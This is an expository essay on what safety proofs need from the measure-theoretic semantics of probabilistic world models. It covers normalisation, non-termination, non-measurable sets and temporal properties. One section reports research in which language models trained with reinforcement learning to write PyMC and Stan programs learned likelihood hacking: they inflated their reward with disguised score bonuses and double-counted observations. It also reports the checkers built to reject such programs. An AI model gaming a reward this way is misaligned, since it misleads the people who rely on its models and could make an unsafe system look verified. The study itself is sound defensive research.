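# What a Safety Proof Needs from the Formal Semantics of a Probabilistic World Model

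## What does a safety proof about a probabilistic world model claim?

In guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI), a developer backs an AI system with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that the system causes harm with at most a stated probability. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced the name for a group of research programmes that share three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that computes or bounds to what degree the AI meets the specification in the world model, and should produce evidence that outsiders can audit.

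The case for a world model starts from the limits of testing. Testers can miss a serious failure, and good test results carry over to deployment only if the inputs there resemble the test inputs. Ordinary formal verification proves properties of code and doesn't rely on a sample of inputs, but it covers only the relation between a system's inputs and its outputs. Harm usually depends on what those outputs do in the world. Whether a braking command is safe, for example, depends on the road, the tyres and the distance to the next car, and a proof can take account of these only if someone has described them in a world model.

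The result is conditional on the model. If the world behaves as the model describes, harm has at most this probability. If the model is wrong, the proof is still valid, but the car may crash anyway. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for model error. If the model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI meets its specification for n steps, then the AI should meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and n at a thousand, this lower bound is about 37%, so even a small chance of error at each step can greatly weaken the guarantee. They also ask that the model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

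### Why write the model as a program?

One candidate language for writing a world model is a probabilistic programming language, whose programs draw random values and may weight their runs by how well they fit observed data. Dalrymple and colleagues favour such languages because one program can mix random draws, ordinary symbolic code and learned components, and because people may be able to read it. They suggest that large language models could write much of the code and human experts could audit it, though they expect predictive accuracy to be a main difficulty. Staton, in the Oxford lecture slides *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, also calls these languages "one good candidate", and then asks who is going to write the model.

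His example is a few lines of Scenic, a language for describing driving scenarios. The program draws a threshold from the range 4 to 7. When the nearest pedestrian comes closer than the threshold, the car releases the throttle and applies the brakes with a strength drawn from a normal distribution centred on 0.8, with limits at 0.5 and 1. Much of the appeal is that someone who has never seen Scenic can follow the program and object to it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees among its research directions, but notes that they remain challenging to construct.

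A program is only text, but a theorem about probabilities must be about a mathematical object. A formal semantics supplies that object by specifying which one each program stands for.

### Definition B.1

In an appendix, Dalrymple and colleagues give a formal version of their framework, Definition B.1. It starts from three sets: actions A, world states S and observations O. Write Δ(X) for the set of probability distributions on X, and P(X) for the set of all subsets of X. With Π as the set of all policies and M as the set of all world models, the four parts have these types:

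```
policy          π : (O × A)* × O → Δ(A)
world model     m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))
specification   ψ : Π × M → [0, 1]
verifier        V : Π × M → P([0, 1])
```

The policy represents the AI. It maps the sequence of past observations and actions, together with the latest observation, to a distribution over the next action. The star marks finite sequences of any length. The policy has no direct access to the state of the world.

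The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over the next observation and the next state. If the modeller commits to exact probabilities, the set has one member. Otherwise it may be a credal set, a collection of distributions, any of which may be correct. The obvious use for a credal set is modelling human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and accurate, so they suggest listing a class of possible behaviours and having the verifier check them all.

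The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model. The number might be the probability of harm or the probability of obeying every traffic rule, so the definition leaves open whether higher is better. Dalrymple and colleagues bound the number so that a specification can be satisfied completely and the pressure to optimise can stop. Because ψ takes the whole policy and the whole model as inputs, it can express a great deal, but the definition leaves out many of the steps needed to compute it. To get the probability of a collision within the next hour, somebody has to choose a starting state (the definition contains none), run the policy and the model in alternation, and decide what to do whenever the model returns several distributions, for instance by taking the worst.

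The verifier returns a set of numbers, typically an interval, meant to locate ψ(π, m). The system counts as guaranteed safe if this set lies in some permissible range. Two details are looser than the surrounding prose, though both are easy to repair. First, the verifier need only compute "or estimate" the value, and the returned set need not contain the true value. The main text holds the strongest kinds of verifier to a stricter standard, a sound bound, which the true probability of failure never exceeds. Second, a footnote on verifiers that keep refining their answer requires, as printed, that the set at an earlier time be contained in the set at a later time, so the estimates can never narrow. Presumably the inclusion should point the other way.

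A more important omission for semantics is that Definition B.1 uses sets and distributions on them without specifying which subsets have probabilities. This is harmless for finite or countable sets, because each outcome has its own weight and the probability of any subset is the sum of its weights. That method fails for positions, speeds and braking forces, which are real numbers. A uniformly random number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of taking any particular value, and adding up zeros does not give the probability of an interval. Staton (2020), in *Probabilistic Programs as Measures*, compares this to a dart that has zero chance of hitting any exact point yet lands somewhere, and solves the problem by assigning probabilities to regions of the board.

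Under uniform probability on an interval, some regions cannot have a probability. *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming* (Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen, 2020) retells the classical argument for this. In 1905 Vitali split the interval from 0 to 1 into countably many disjoint pieces, each a shifted copy of the others, with shifts wrapping round at the end. Shifting should not change length, so all the pieces must have the same length. Their total length should be 1, but it is zero if each piece has length zero and infinite if each has positive length. A continuous model therefore has to come with a list of the sets that do have probabilities, and Δ(O × S) has no settled meaning until someone supplies that list. A standard choice exists for real numbers, and omitting it from the proposal is hardly a mistake, but a machine-checked proof has to state it.

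### A car and an obstacle

For example, a car travels at 10 m/s and is 10 m from an obstacle when it starts to brake. Its deceleration B is uncertain and is modelled as uniform between 4 and 8 m/s². A car at speed v needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, which here is 50/B, so it collides exactly when 50/B > 10, or B < 5. The values from 4 to 5 make up a quarter of the range, so the probability of a collision is 1/4.

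Turning that simple arithmetic into a statement about code requires the following terms, which Dahlqvist and colleagues set out in full.

- An event, or measurable set, is a set of outcomes to which the model assigns a probability. Example: the decelerations from 4 up to but not including 5.
- A sigma-algebra is the collection of all the events. It contains the empty set and is closed under complement and countable union. Example: the Borel sets, the smallest sigma-algebra on the real numbers that contains every interval.
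- A probability measure gives each event a number of at least 0 and the whole space the number 1, and it adds up correctly over countably many disjoint events. Example: for an interval of decelerations between 4 and 8, its length divided by 4.
- A measurable function is one for which the inputs that lead into any given event themselves form an event. Example: the map from b to 50/b, where the stopping distances above 10 m come from decelerations below 5.
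- A kernel returns a measure for each input and depends measurably on that input. Example: the map from the car's speed v to the distribution of its stopping distance v²/(2B).
- An operational semantics describes how a program runs step by step, including its random draws. Example: take the next random number u between 0 and 1, set b to 4 + 4u, divide 50 by b, compare the result with 10.
- A denotational semantics assigns each program a mathematical object, built from the objects of its parts. Example: the braking program denotes the measure that gives 1/4 to "true" and 3/4 to "false".

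In the notation of Staton's tutorial, the model looks like this:

```
let b = sample(uniform(4, 8)) in
let d = return(50 / b) in
return(d > 10)
```

The output is "true" if the car collides. Staton gives a meaning to each construct. A `sample` statement denotes the distribution it draws from. A `return` statement denotes a Dirac measure, which puts all its weight on one value. A `let x = t in u` denotes an integral, which averages the meaning of u over all possible values of x, weighted by the measure that t denotes.

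Work from the bottom up. For a fixed distance d, the last line puts weight 1 on the truth value of "d > 10". In the second line the distance has only one possible value for a given b, so averaging over it just replaces d by 50/b. The first line then averages over b, which has density 1/4 between 4 and 8. Writing [50/b > 10] for the number that is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 when it fails, the weight on "true" is

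```
∫₄⁸ ¼ · [50/b > 10] db  =  ∫₄⁵ ¼ db  =  ¼
```

The same calculation gives 3/4 for "false". The two weights add to 1, so the program denotes a probability measure. Each step of the derivation applied the rule for one construct, so a machine can check it. The derivation did not depend on a diagram of the car or a sample of runs.

The operational view gives the same number. Staton treats a run as a deterministic function of a list of random seeds. Here there is one seed u, and the car collides when 4 + 4u is below 5, that is, when u is below 1/4. If the code instead computes b as 8 − 4u, the seed 0.1, which gave a deceleration of 4.4 and a collision, gives 7.6 and a stop after about 6.6 m. The two programs can behave differently on the same seed, but they denote the same measure, so one proof about that measure covers both.

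In Definition B.1's terms, the policy is "brake", the world model treats the whole stop as one step and returns a single distribution, and ψ is the probability of a collision. A correct verifier could return the exact value 1/4, or an interval such as 0 to 0.3.

### From code to a running system

A safety proof about a probabilistic world model claims an upper bound on the probability of a harmful event. The model's code denotes a measure, which assigns a probability to the harmful event defined by the specification. The verifier proves the bound and issues a certificate, a piece of evidence checkable by a small, trusted program. Somebody then relies on the bound when a real system runs.

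Suppose the tolerated risk for the car is 0.3. The certificate could consist of two facts: a deceleration of 5 or more gives a stopping distance of 10 m or less, and the values below 5 occupy 1 of the 4 units in the range. A verifier can check them with an inequality and a division. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even when a proof is very hard to find, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check it, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. If the tolerated risk is one in a thousand, no sound verifier can approve this policy, so the policy has to change. A car that starts to brake at 12.5 m never collides in the model, because even the weakest braking stops it in that distance.

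The chain makes four demands on the semantics.

1. The program must denote a probability distribution, with total weight 1. The braking program does. A program that may run forever, or that weights its runs by data, can denote something else. *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, a 2026 paper on such programs, uses a semantics of s-finite kernels, countable sums of kernels with bounded total weight, and nothing in that definition makes the total come to 1.

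2. The harmful outcomes must form an event. "The car stops beyond 10 m" is an interval of distances and causes no trouble. A specification may also define harm through a learned classifier, a counterfactual or a property of an endless run, and then somebody has to show that the set it picks out belongs to the sigma-algebra.

3. Meanings must combine. A full driving model contains brakes, sensors, pedestrians and weather, and Dalrymple and colleagues want to split the overall proof into obligations on the separate components. That works only if the meaning of the whole program follows from the meanings of its parts. Kernels have the right shape for this: an engineer could replace the first line of the braking program with a detailed brake module and integrate over its output as before.

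4. The denoted measure must agree with the simulator that people run. Semanticists have a name for a theorem that links the two kinds of semantics, adequacy. Staton, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Semantics for probabilistic programming*, proved one for an idealised version of Anglican, a probabilistic programming language, and *An Adequate While-Language for Stochastic Hybrid Computation* (2025) contains another, for programs that mix random choice with continuous physical processes. An operational semantics is itself a piece of mathematics, though, and the one for the braking program works with exact real numbers and a truly random seed. On a computer the deceleration has finitely many digits and comes from a pseudo-random generator, so the share of seeds that end in a collision need not be exactly 1/4.

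## When does a world-model program define a probability distribution?

The braking program draws one random number and always stops, so its weights automatically add up to 1. A realistic world model also has to use data, such as crash records, sensor logs and brake tests. Once a program weights its runs by data, the weights can add up to anything from zero to infinity.

### Samples, observations and scores

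Besides `sample`, a program can use two statements that change the weight of a run. `observe` multiplies the weight by the probability of a piece of data given that run, and `score` multiplies it by any positive number the programmer chooses.

Jacobs (2021), in *Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming*, explains observation through rejection sampling. For example, a program might roll two dice, observe that they sum to 8, and return the value of the first die. The simplest method is to run the program many times and discard every run with a different sum. Of the 36 possible rolls, 5 remain, so the first die shows 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 with probability 1/5 each. To avoid wasting most of the runs, the program can roll only the first die and multiply the run's weight by the probability that the second die brings the sum to 8. That probability is 1/6 after a roll of 2 to 6 and zero after a 1, so the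 answer is the same.

Now suppose an inspection has shown that the car can brake at 4.5 m/s² or more:

```
let b = sample(uniform(4, 8)) in
observe(b >= 4.5);
let d = return(50 / b) in
return(d > 10)
```

The runs with b between 4.5 and 5 end in a collision and have a total weight of 1/8. Those with b above 5 stop in time and have a total weight of 3/4. The program therefore denotes an unnormalised measure with total weight 7/8, which is the normalising constant Z. Dividing by Z gives a collision probability of 1/7. A verifier that skipped this division would report 1/8, which is too low. To bound the risk from above, a verifier needs an upper bound on the weight of the harmful runs and a lower bound on Z.

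The division works only if Z is positive and finite. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) builds this condition into the definition of the posterior, the distribution after conditioning on the data. If the inspection report lists b as at least 9, no run survives and the collision probability is 0/0. The model contradicts the data, and one of them should be corrected. Someone writing a careless proof could instead note that the harmful weight is zero, which is below any tolerated risk, and approve the car.

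An infinite Z is harder to notice, because a simulation would still print an answer, since any finite number of runs has a finite total weight. For example, a program might draw x from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then multiply the weight by exp(x²). The density of x shrinks like exp(−x²/2), so the product grows without limit in both directions. The total weight over the whole line is therefore infinite, even though every bounded interval has finite weight, and it cannot be normalized into a probability distribution.

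### Exact readings

Two dice can sum to exactly 8 with positive probability, but in a continuous model every exact length has probability zero. An exact measurement, taken literally, therefore always makes Z zero. The usual fix is to multiply the weight by a probability density, which is probability per unit of length, so its value depends on the unit.

Jacobs gives an example in which changing the units changes a program's estimate. The program draws a person's height from a normal distribution with mean 1.7 m and standard deviation 0.5 m, then tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the program observes a measurement of 2.0 m with a standard error of 0.1 m. Otherwise it observes nothing. In Anglican, the estimated mean height was about 1.81 m. When Jacobs rewrote the program in centimetres, the estimate was about 170 cm.

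The result depends on the unit of length because the heads runs are weighted by a density and the tails runs keep a weight of 1. In metres, the density of the reading on heads is about 0.66, so the heads runs, whose average height is 1.99 m, get about 40% of the total weight. In centimetres, the density is 0.0066 and they get less than 1%. Changing the unit has roughly the same effect as replacing a tape measure accurate to the nearest metre with one accurate to the nearest centimetre. Jacobs doesn't consider this a fatal problem, since practitioners can avoid writing such programs, but he also finds paradoxes in programs without branches.

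The way an observation is described can change a probability even when the units agree. Suppose two cars have independent decelerations, each uniform between 4 and 8, and a log records that they braked exactly equally hard. If "equally" means that the difference is close to 0, their common deceleration is still uniform, and the chance that it is below 5 is 1/4. If it means that the ratio is close to 1, the allowed gap grows with the deceleration, so hard braking gets more weight and the chance falls to 3/16. If the tolerated risk of a deceleration below 5 is 0.2, the policy fails under the first description and passes under the second. Saad notes that there is no canonical way to condition on two continuous quantities being equal.

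An exact reading therefore needs extra information about which nearby readings it stands for. Jacobs has the programmer specify a shrinking interval in the `observe` statement. Saad objects that probabilities computed this way, one event at a time, need not form a single conditional distribution. He asks the modeller to name a fixed measured quantity and uses a disintegration, which is a family of distributions, one for each possible reading. Each distribution assigns probability 1 to the outcomes that produce its reading, and averaging the distributions over the readings gives back the original model.

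His example draws x from a normal distribution centred on 0 and observes that x² = 4. The correct result is that x is −2 or 2, with probability 1/2 each. The density method fails here because x determines x², so almost every run gets weight zero. Some systems then return zero-weight runs without warning, while others make the user add noise, which changes the model. A disintegration handles this case, but its answer can be changed on any set of readings with total probability zero, so it is meaningful for readings that arrive at random but not for one isolated value.

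A safety proof can instead condition on the interval that the instrument reports. A length between 1.995 m and 2.005 m has positive probability, so the conditional probability can be computed by ordinary division, and the result doesn't depend on the unit of length.

### Likelihood hacking

Besides being the number we divide by, Z measures how well a program predicted the data. Statisticians call it the marginal likelihood and use it to compare models. It is therefore an obvious reward for training a language model to write world models, a task Dalrymple and colleagues would like language models to do. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues tried this reward in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis* and got programs that raised Z without predicting anything better.

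Write Z(y) for the normalising constant when the data are y. A proper statistical model spreads a total probability of 1 over all the data sets that might have turned up:

```
∫ Z(y) dy = 1        (a sum if the data are discrete)
```

Karwowski and colleagues define a program as likelihood hacking if the total of Z(y) over all possible data differs from 1 for at least one setting of its input parameters. This condition is separate from the earlier one, that Z(y) is positive and finite for the data at hand. A program that meets the earlier condition has a posterior, and a proof about that posterior can be valid even if the program likelihood hacks. But Z(y) is a fair score only if the total is 1. For example, multiplying every weight by 10,000 leaves the posterior unchanged, because the factor cancels, but multiplies the score by 10,000.

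Observing the same datum twice is one way to break the condition. Take a measurement y from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. One observation multiplies the weight by the density, whose integral over y is 1. Two observations multiply it by the density squared:

```
∫ [1/(σ√(2π)) · exp(−(y−μ)²/(2σ²))]² dy
    =  1/(2πσ²) · ∫ exp(−(y−μ)²/σ²) dy
    =  1/(2πσ²) · σ√π
    =  1/(2σ√π)
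```

At σ = 0.1 the total is 2.82, nearly three times what it should be. A larger σ can make the total too small. At σ = 1, the value in the paper's example of double counting, it is only 0.28. The total also depends on the unit. If 0.1 means 0.1 m, rewriting the program in centimetres makes σ equal to 10 and the total 0.028. A proper model has a total of 1 in any unit. Double counting also makes the posterior for μ too narrow, because the program treats one measurement as two independent ones.

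Other exploits add two densities where a proper mixture would average them, or set a parameter from the data and then "predict" the same data with it. The most common exploit in training was adding a bonus through `score`, which is `pm.Potential` in PyMC, a Python library for probabilistic programs. Some programs labelled the bonus "regularisation" or "bias_prior", as though it were ordinary modelling practice.

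One such bonus added −10·log(p + 10⁻⁶) to the log weight, where p was the chance of heads. Suppose instead that p is the failure rate of a brake, with a uniform prior, and that the brake has failed in all three tests. The posterior mean of p is 0.8 without the bonus and 0.8 in a million with it. Both posteriors are probability distributions, and a verifier could use the second to prove the brake safe.

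#### What the training runs produced

Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open language model, to write PyMC programs that model three coin flips. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each program's reward with the average for its prompt. The reward was the logarithm of Z for the observed flips, estimated by simulation and capped at 20. They requested 800 programs per training step, and the two runs lasted 29 and 28 steps.

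Cheating is easy to measure with three coin flips, because they have only eight possible outcomes and the researchers could add up Z over all of them. A proper model gives no outcome a probability above 1, so a reward earned without cheating is never positive.

The first periodic check, at step 5, found one improper program among the eight examined in each run. The paper's list of exploits includes two earlier programs, one from step 0 with a reward of 7.62 and one from step 1 that reached the cap. A reward of 20 corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million. Every program with a reward above 3 contained a score bonus.

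These results are good evidence that exploits are easy to find, but weaker evidence that training made them much more common. Only 64 of 17,522 valid programs in the first run and 42 of 17,042 in the second had a positive reward, though this count excludes inflated scores that stayed below zero. Programs with `pm.Potential` made up 4.6% and 3.6% of the valid ones, compared with an exploit rate of 0.79% in a sample from untrained models. But that sample came from seven other language models, and a heuristic classifier counted the exploits. The prompt also listed `pm.Potential` as an allowed construct.

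In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote regression models in Stan, another widely used probabilistic language. One program added the squared prediction errors to its log score, so worse predictions raised the score. It got a reward of 1,841.57, compared with an average of −2.86. Its Z would be infinite without a limit on the slope, but the evaluator integrated over a bounded range. Training didn't make such programs reliably more frequent. The 95% interval for the trend in hacking included zero, and the variety of programs collapsed. One of the system prompts had offered a "compact high-score pattern" in which the program scores y twice, so the model hardly had to discover that particular trick itself.

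#### A language without the exploits

Karwowski and colleagues then define a restricted language with three rules. A program must observe each data point exactly once, with an `observe` statement, and may use it as an ordinary value only afterwards. It cannot use `score`. Observations must come from proper distributions, so a program can mix densities but cannot add them. They prove that every program in this language satisfies ∫ Z(y) dy = 1, for every setting of its parameters.

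The proof works through a program piece by piece. A `return` or `sample` statement has total weight 1. An `observe` statement contributes the density of its datum, which integrates to 1 over the datum's possible values. When one piece follows another, the two use separate data, so we can integrate over the second piece's data first. This gives 1 whatever value the first piece passed on, leaving the first piece's own total, which is also 1. The branches of a conditional must use the same data, so the conditional's total is a weighted average of the branches' totals, which are both 1.

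This makes Z a sensible reward again. On fresh data, the expected log score of a proper program equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the program's predictions are from the true distribution, so the most accurate program scores highest on average. This result doesn't apply to the coin-flip experiment, which rewarded programs on training data.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a usable posterior for every data set. A safe program can still have an infinite Z(y) at isolated data points, as the paper notes. It can also have Z(y) = 0, for instance if it assigns probability 1 to heads and the coin lands tails. A safety proof that conditions on particular data must show that Z is positive and finite for those data.

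The researchers built two checkers from these rules. SafePyMC inspects a compiled PyMC model and rejects score terms, custom densities and observations that aren't tied to the supplied data. It rejected all 20 exploits in a hand-picked test set and accepted one honest program. A ban on `pm.Potential` alone would have caught all 20, and one honest program is little evidence about false alarms. In a larger test of 37,339 valid programs, SafePyMC rejected all 116 with a positive reward. It can't be complete, because Python lets a program alter its own objects while running.

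SafeStan checks the source code of Stan programs, whose stricter syntax leaves less room for cheating. In a 12-step training run with the full compiler check switched off, it penalised eight of 4,800 programs, five of them only because a comment mentioned `pm.Potential`. Exact audits found 11 improper programs among 961 sampled from runs without a gate and none among 638 from runs with one. Only 218 of the 638 came from the SafeStan run; the others came from runs in which a language model judged the programs. At the ungated rate, a sample of 218 would contain no improper program about 8% of the time, so finding none in the SafeStan run is only mild evidence that SafeStan prevents them.

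The restrictions are moderately limiting. A language model tried to translate 1,163 published Stan models into SafeStan, and 62% needed no change or a mechanical one. The researchers ran the originals and the translations to check that the results matched. The most common obstacle was an improper prior, a starting distribution with infinite total weight. Replacing improper priors with very wide proper ones and adding a built-in mixture operator is projected to raise the share to 79.5%.

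### Runs that never end

The restricted language has no recursion, so its programs always finish. A world model with a loop, such as one that simulates a car until the trip is over, may run forever. If 69% of runs end safely, 1% end in harm and 30% never end, the returned outcomes have a total weight of only 0.7, even though the program has observed no data.

The strict reading counts only runs that finish and report harm, which gives 1%. The liberal reading, as *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2023) defines it, adds the 30% probability of never finishing, which gives 31%. Dividing the 1% by the 70% probability of finishing gives 1/70, or about 1.4%.

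Without further information, a safety proof can establish only that the probability of harm is at most 31%. It can use the 1% figure if a separate proof shows that the endless runs are harmless. This is easy if the program stops at the first crash, because an endless run is then a drive without a crash, and the probability of harm is exactly 1%. But if the loop is a numerical solver that fails to converge in the most violent manoeuvres, an endless run doesn't show whether the car crashed.

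The 1.4% figure is the share of finished runs that end in harm. It is not an upper bound on the probability of harm across all runs, because if even one of the 30 percentage points of unfinished runs involves a crash, the true figure is 2%. A test script can easily produce the 1.4% figure by accident if it drops every run that times out and averages the rest.

Dividing by Z after an observation is legitimate because the discarded runs are inconsistent with the data, but failing to finish does not make a run inconsistent with the data. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (2015) therefore gives a semantics that tracks the probability of non-termination separately. Suppose a sensor log rules out safe runs that account for 50 of the 69 percentage points of safe probability. That leaves 19 points for safe endings, 1 for harm and 30 for endless runs. The probability of harm is then between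 1/50 (2%), if none of the endless runs count as harmful, and 31/50 (62%), if all of them do. Discarding the endless runs as well would give 1/20 (5%). *Bayesian Inference in Quantum Programs* (2025) repeats an argument from earlier work that dividing by the probability of finishing makes sense only for programs that finish with probability 1.

All the readings agree for programs that end with probability one, even if an endless run is possible. A program that tosses a fair coin until it lands heads could run forever, but the probability of that is zero. Proving that a given loop ends with probability one can be hard, and no algorithm can decide it for every program.

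### Infinite expected harm

A program can finish every time, have total weight 1 and still give no finite answer to a reasonable question. Let the car's deceleration be uniform between 0 and 8, to allow for nearly useless brakes. A collision now has probability 5/8. The average stopping distance, however, is

```
∫₀⁸ ⅛ · (50/b) db  =  ∞
```

Decelerations between 2 and 4 contribute about 4.3 m to this average. Those between 1 and 2 contribute the same amount, as do those between 1/2 and 1, and so on without end, so the average is infinite. Simulation is a poor way to discover this, because the average over any finite number of runs is finite and tends to grow only slowly with the number of runs.

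A specification that limited the expected stopping distance would therefore be useless for this model, since every policy that leaves some chance of such a stop would have an infinite expected distance. Dalrymple and colleagues require specifications to take values between 0 and 1, which rules out this case because the average of such values under a probability distribution is also between 0 and 1. For example, capping the distance at 100 m and dividing by 100 gives an expected value of about 0.24.

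With a cap, a stop after 100 m counts the same as one after 10 km. If the difference matters, the specification can use a societal risk curve, as Dalrymple and colleagues call it, which sets a tolerated frequency for each size of accident. In this model the car needs more than 10 m to stop with probability 5/8, more than 100 m with probability 1/16 and more than 1 km with probability 1/160. A specification can set a separate limit on each of these probabilities.

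## Does every set of harmful outcomes have a probability?

Each limit on that risk curve concerns an interval of stopping distances, and every interval has a probability. Specifications for a driving system also use phrases such as "ever", "at any moment" or "when it could have done better". These describe more complicated sets of outcomes, and some sets have no probability.

### Sets without a length

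Vitali's argument needs a set whose shifted copies fill the interval from 0 to 1 without overlapping. Sort the numbers in the interval into families, putting two numbers in the same family if they differ by a fraction (a ratio of whole numbers). For example, 0.3 and 0.8 are in the same family, but 1/√2 is in a different one. Pick one number from each family and call the set V. Then shift V by each fraction from 0 up to 1, wrapping around at the end of the interval. The copies don't overlap, because no two members of V differ by a fraction. Together they cover the interval, because every number differs by a fraction from the member of V in its own family. These copies are the countably many equal pieces whose lengths cannot add up to 1, so V's length is undefined, and so is the probability that a uniformly random number lands in V.

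Picking one number from each family requires the axiom of choice, which guarantees that such a selection exists but gives no rule for making it. Proving that a non-measurable set exists requires some form of this axiom. Robert Solovay showed this in 1964 by constructing a version of set theory that lacks the axiom and in which every set of real numbers is measurable. His construction relies on a technical assumption that most set theorists accept.

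No ordinary program can test whether a number is in V. A program that reads a number digit by digit has to answer after finitely many digits, so it gives the same answer for every number that starts with those digits. The numbers it accepts therefore form a countable collection of intervals, which has a length. An idealised program that calculates with exact real numbers cannot test this either. Each finite path through its branches and loops corresponds to finitely many comparisons between measurable functions. There are countably many paths, so the accepted inputs are a countable union of events. The problem does not arise on an actual computer, because a 64-bit number has finitely many possible values and every subset of a finite set can be an event.

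If the specification is a program that inspects a finite record of a run and returns yes or no, the harmful set is an event. The harmful set can lack a probability only when the specification refers to infinitely many things, such as all future steps or all instants in an interval.

### Harm at any future step

In discrete time, infinitely many steps cause no difficulty. *Decisiveness of Stochastic Systems and its Application to Hybrid Models* (Bouyer, Brihaye and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard construction for a system whose next state depends on its current state through a kernel. The construction starts with cylinders, which are sets of runs defined by conditions on finitely many steps, such as all runs that begin in A₀ and are in A₁ after one step. Integrating the kernel step by step gives each cylinder a probability. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem then extends these probabilities to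 exactly one probability measure on the sigma-algebra that the cylinders generate.

Let B be the set of harmful states, for example those in which the car is touching a pedestrian. The runs that ever reach B are

```
{s₀ ∈ B} ∪ {s₁ ∈ B} ∪ {s₂ ∈ B} ∪ …
```

Each set in this union is a cylinder and there are countably many of them, so "harm is ever reached" is an event if B is one. Its probability is the limit of the probabilities of reaching B within n steps. A proof that bounds the risk by 1% for every finite horizon therefore also bounds the probability of ever reaching B by 1%. Countable additivity also lets a verifier add up infinitely many small risks. If the chance of a crash is at most 1% in the first year and the bound halves every year, the chance that the car ever crashes is at most 2%.

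Developers usually write formal specifications in a temporal logic, whose formulas combine basic statements about a state ("the speed is above 10 m/s") with words such as "until" and "eventually". Probabilistic computation tree logic also allows statements about probability inside other statements. For example, a formula might require that a car never enter a state from which the probability of a crash within ten steps exceeds 0.1%.

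We can show that this formula defines an event by working from the inside out. "A crash within ten steps" is a finite union of cylinders. Integrating a kernel ten times gives its probability as a function of the starting state. This function is measurable because a kernel depends measurably on its input, so the states where it exceeds 0.1% form a measurable set D. "Never enters D" is the complement of "ever reaches D", which is an event by the previous argument. The same method works for every formula of the logic. Bouyer and colleagues rely on a similar set, the states from which the system avoids B with probability 1, which is also measurable.

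Omega-regular properties describe endless runs using a finite memory. An example is "every request for the driver to take over is eventually followed by a takeover". A finite automaton reads which atomic predicates (basic statements about states) hold at each step and updates its memory by a fixed rule. It accepts or rejects the run according to which memory states recur for ever. Whether it is in memory state q at step n depends on finitely many steps of the run. It is in q infinitely often if, for every m, it is in q at some step n after m, so the runs where this happens form a countable intersection of countable unions of events. The set of accepted runs is a finite combination of such sets, so it has a probability. The only condition on the atomic predicates is that each picks out an event. The usual reference for this result is Vardi's *Automatic Verification of Probabilistic Concurrent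 Finite-State Programs* (1985).

The restriction to such a language matters even for a system with two states. An endless sequence of fair coin tosses, read as binary digits, is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, so "this number is in V" is a property of coin tosses that has no probability. Katoen, in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, first defines a property as any set of infinite traces. He postpones the question of measurability until he has identified a class of measurable properties, which includes every property expressible in linear temporal logic.

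### Learned predicates

"A pedestrian is in danger" is hard to define by a formula over pixels, so an atomic predicate may be the output of a neural network. A fixed network of the standard kind is a finite chain of matrix multiplications, additions and simple continuous functions such as max(0, z), so it computes a continuous function, which is measurable. If the network outputs a danger score and the specification counts every score above 0.5 as harm, the harmful inputs form an open set, so every input close enough to a harmful one is also harmful. Rounding a score or picking the class with the highest score makes the output discontinuous, but only divides the inputs into countably many measurable pieces. A network that makes random draws when evaluated is a kernel, and the draws become part of the run.

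A robustness specification might concern whether some change of at most a given size to the image raises the score above 0.5. The set of images for which this happens is a union of uncountably many sets, one for each possible change. But each of these sets is open, and any union of open sets is open.

A learned predicate therefore has a probability, but it is the probability that the network classifies an outcome as dangerous. This probability leaves out any dangerous outcomes that the network misses, and measurability doesn't correct for them.

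### Harm at a single instant

In continuous time, "harm at some instant" is a union over all real times t. A sigma-algebra need not be closed under uncountable unions, so this set may have no probability, as the following example shows.

Let U be uniformly random between 0 and 1, and let the process X be 1 at time U and 0 at every other time. At a fixed time t, X is 1 only if U equals t, which has probability zero. So at any finite list of times, X has the same joint distribution as a process that is constantly 0, yet X reaches 1 in every run. A simulator that checks X a billion times a second almost surely records only zeros. Even checking every rational time would almost surely miss the spike, because there are only countably many rational times.

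The distributions at fixed times therefore don't determine the probability of harm. In the sigma-algebra that these times generate on the set of all paths, each event depends on the path's values at no more than countably many times, so "the path is 1 at some instant" is not an event. The smallest event that contains it has probability 1, and the largest event inside it has probability 0.

Harm has a probability in this example because the model includes U itself, and that probability is 1. Harm no longer has a probability if the spike occurs at time U only when U is in V. At each fixed time t, the outcomes with X = 1 are either those with U = t or none, and both sets are events with probability zero. But X now reaches 1 exactly when U is in V, and that set of outcomes has no probability. *Theory Stochastic_Processes*, Pardillo Laursen's library file for the proof assistant Isabelle, requires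 only that a stochastic process be measurable at each separate time, so this process meets the definition.

#### Conditions on the paths

Suppose X is measurable at each time, its paths are right-continuous, and the harmful set B is open. Just after any time t, the process is still close to its value at t, so a path that is in B at time t stays in B for a short interval afterwards. That interval contains a rational time. "Harm at some instant" is therefore the same set as "harm at some rational instant", which is a countable union of events, so it has a probability. A simulator with exact values will also detect the harm once its time step is shorter than the visit to B. The same argument works for left-continuous paths, using an interval just before t.

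Continuous paths don't guarantee that a process is measurable. A reader's comment on Almost Sure's *Stochastic Processes, Indistinguishability and Modifications* (2009), a post on a mathematics blog, gives an example in which each path stays at one height forever, and that height is a non-measurable function of the outcome. Every path is continuous, but the process isn't measurable at any time.

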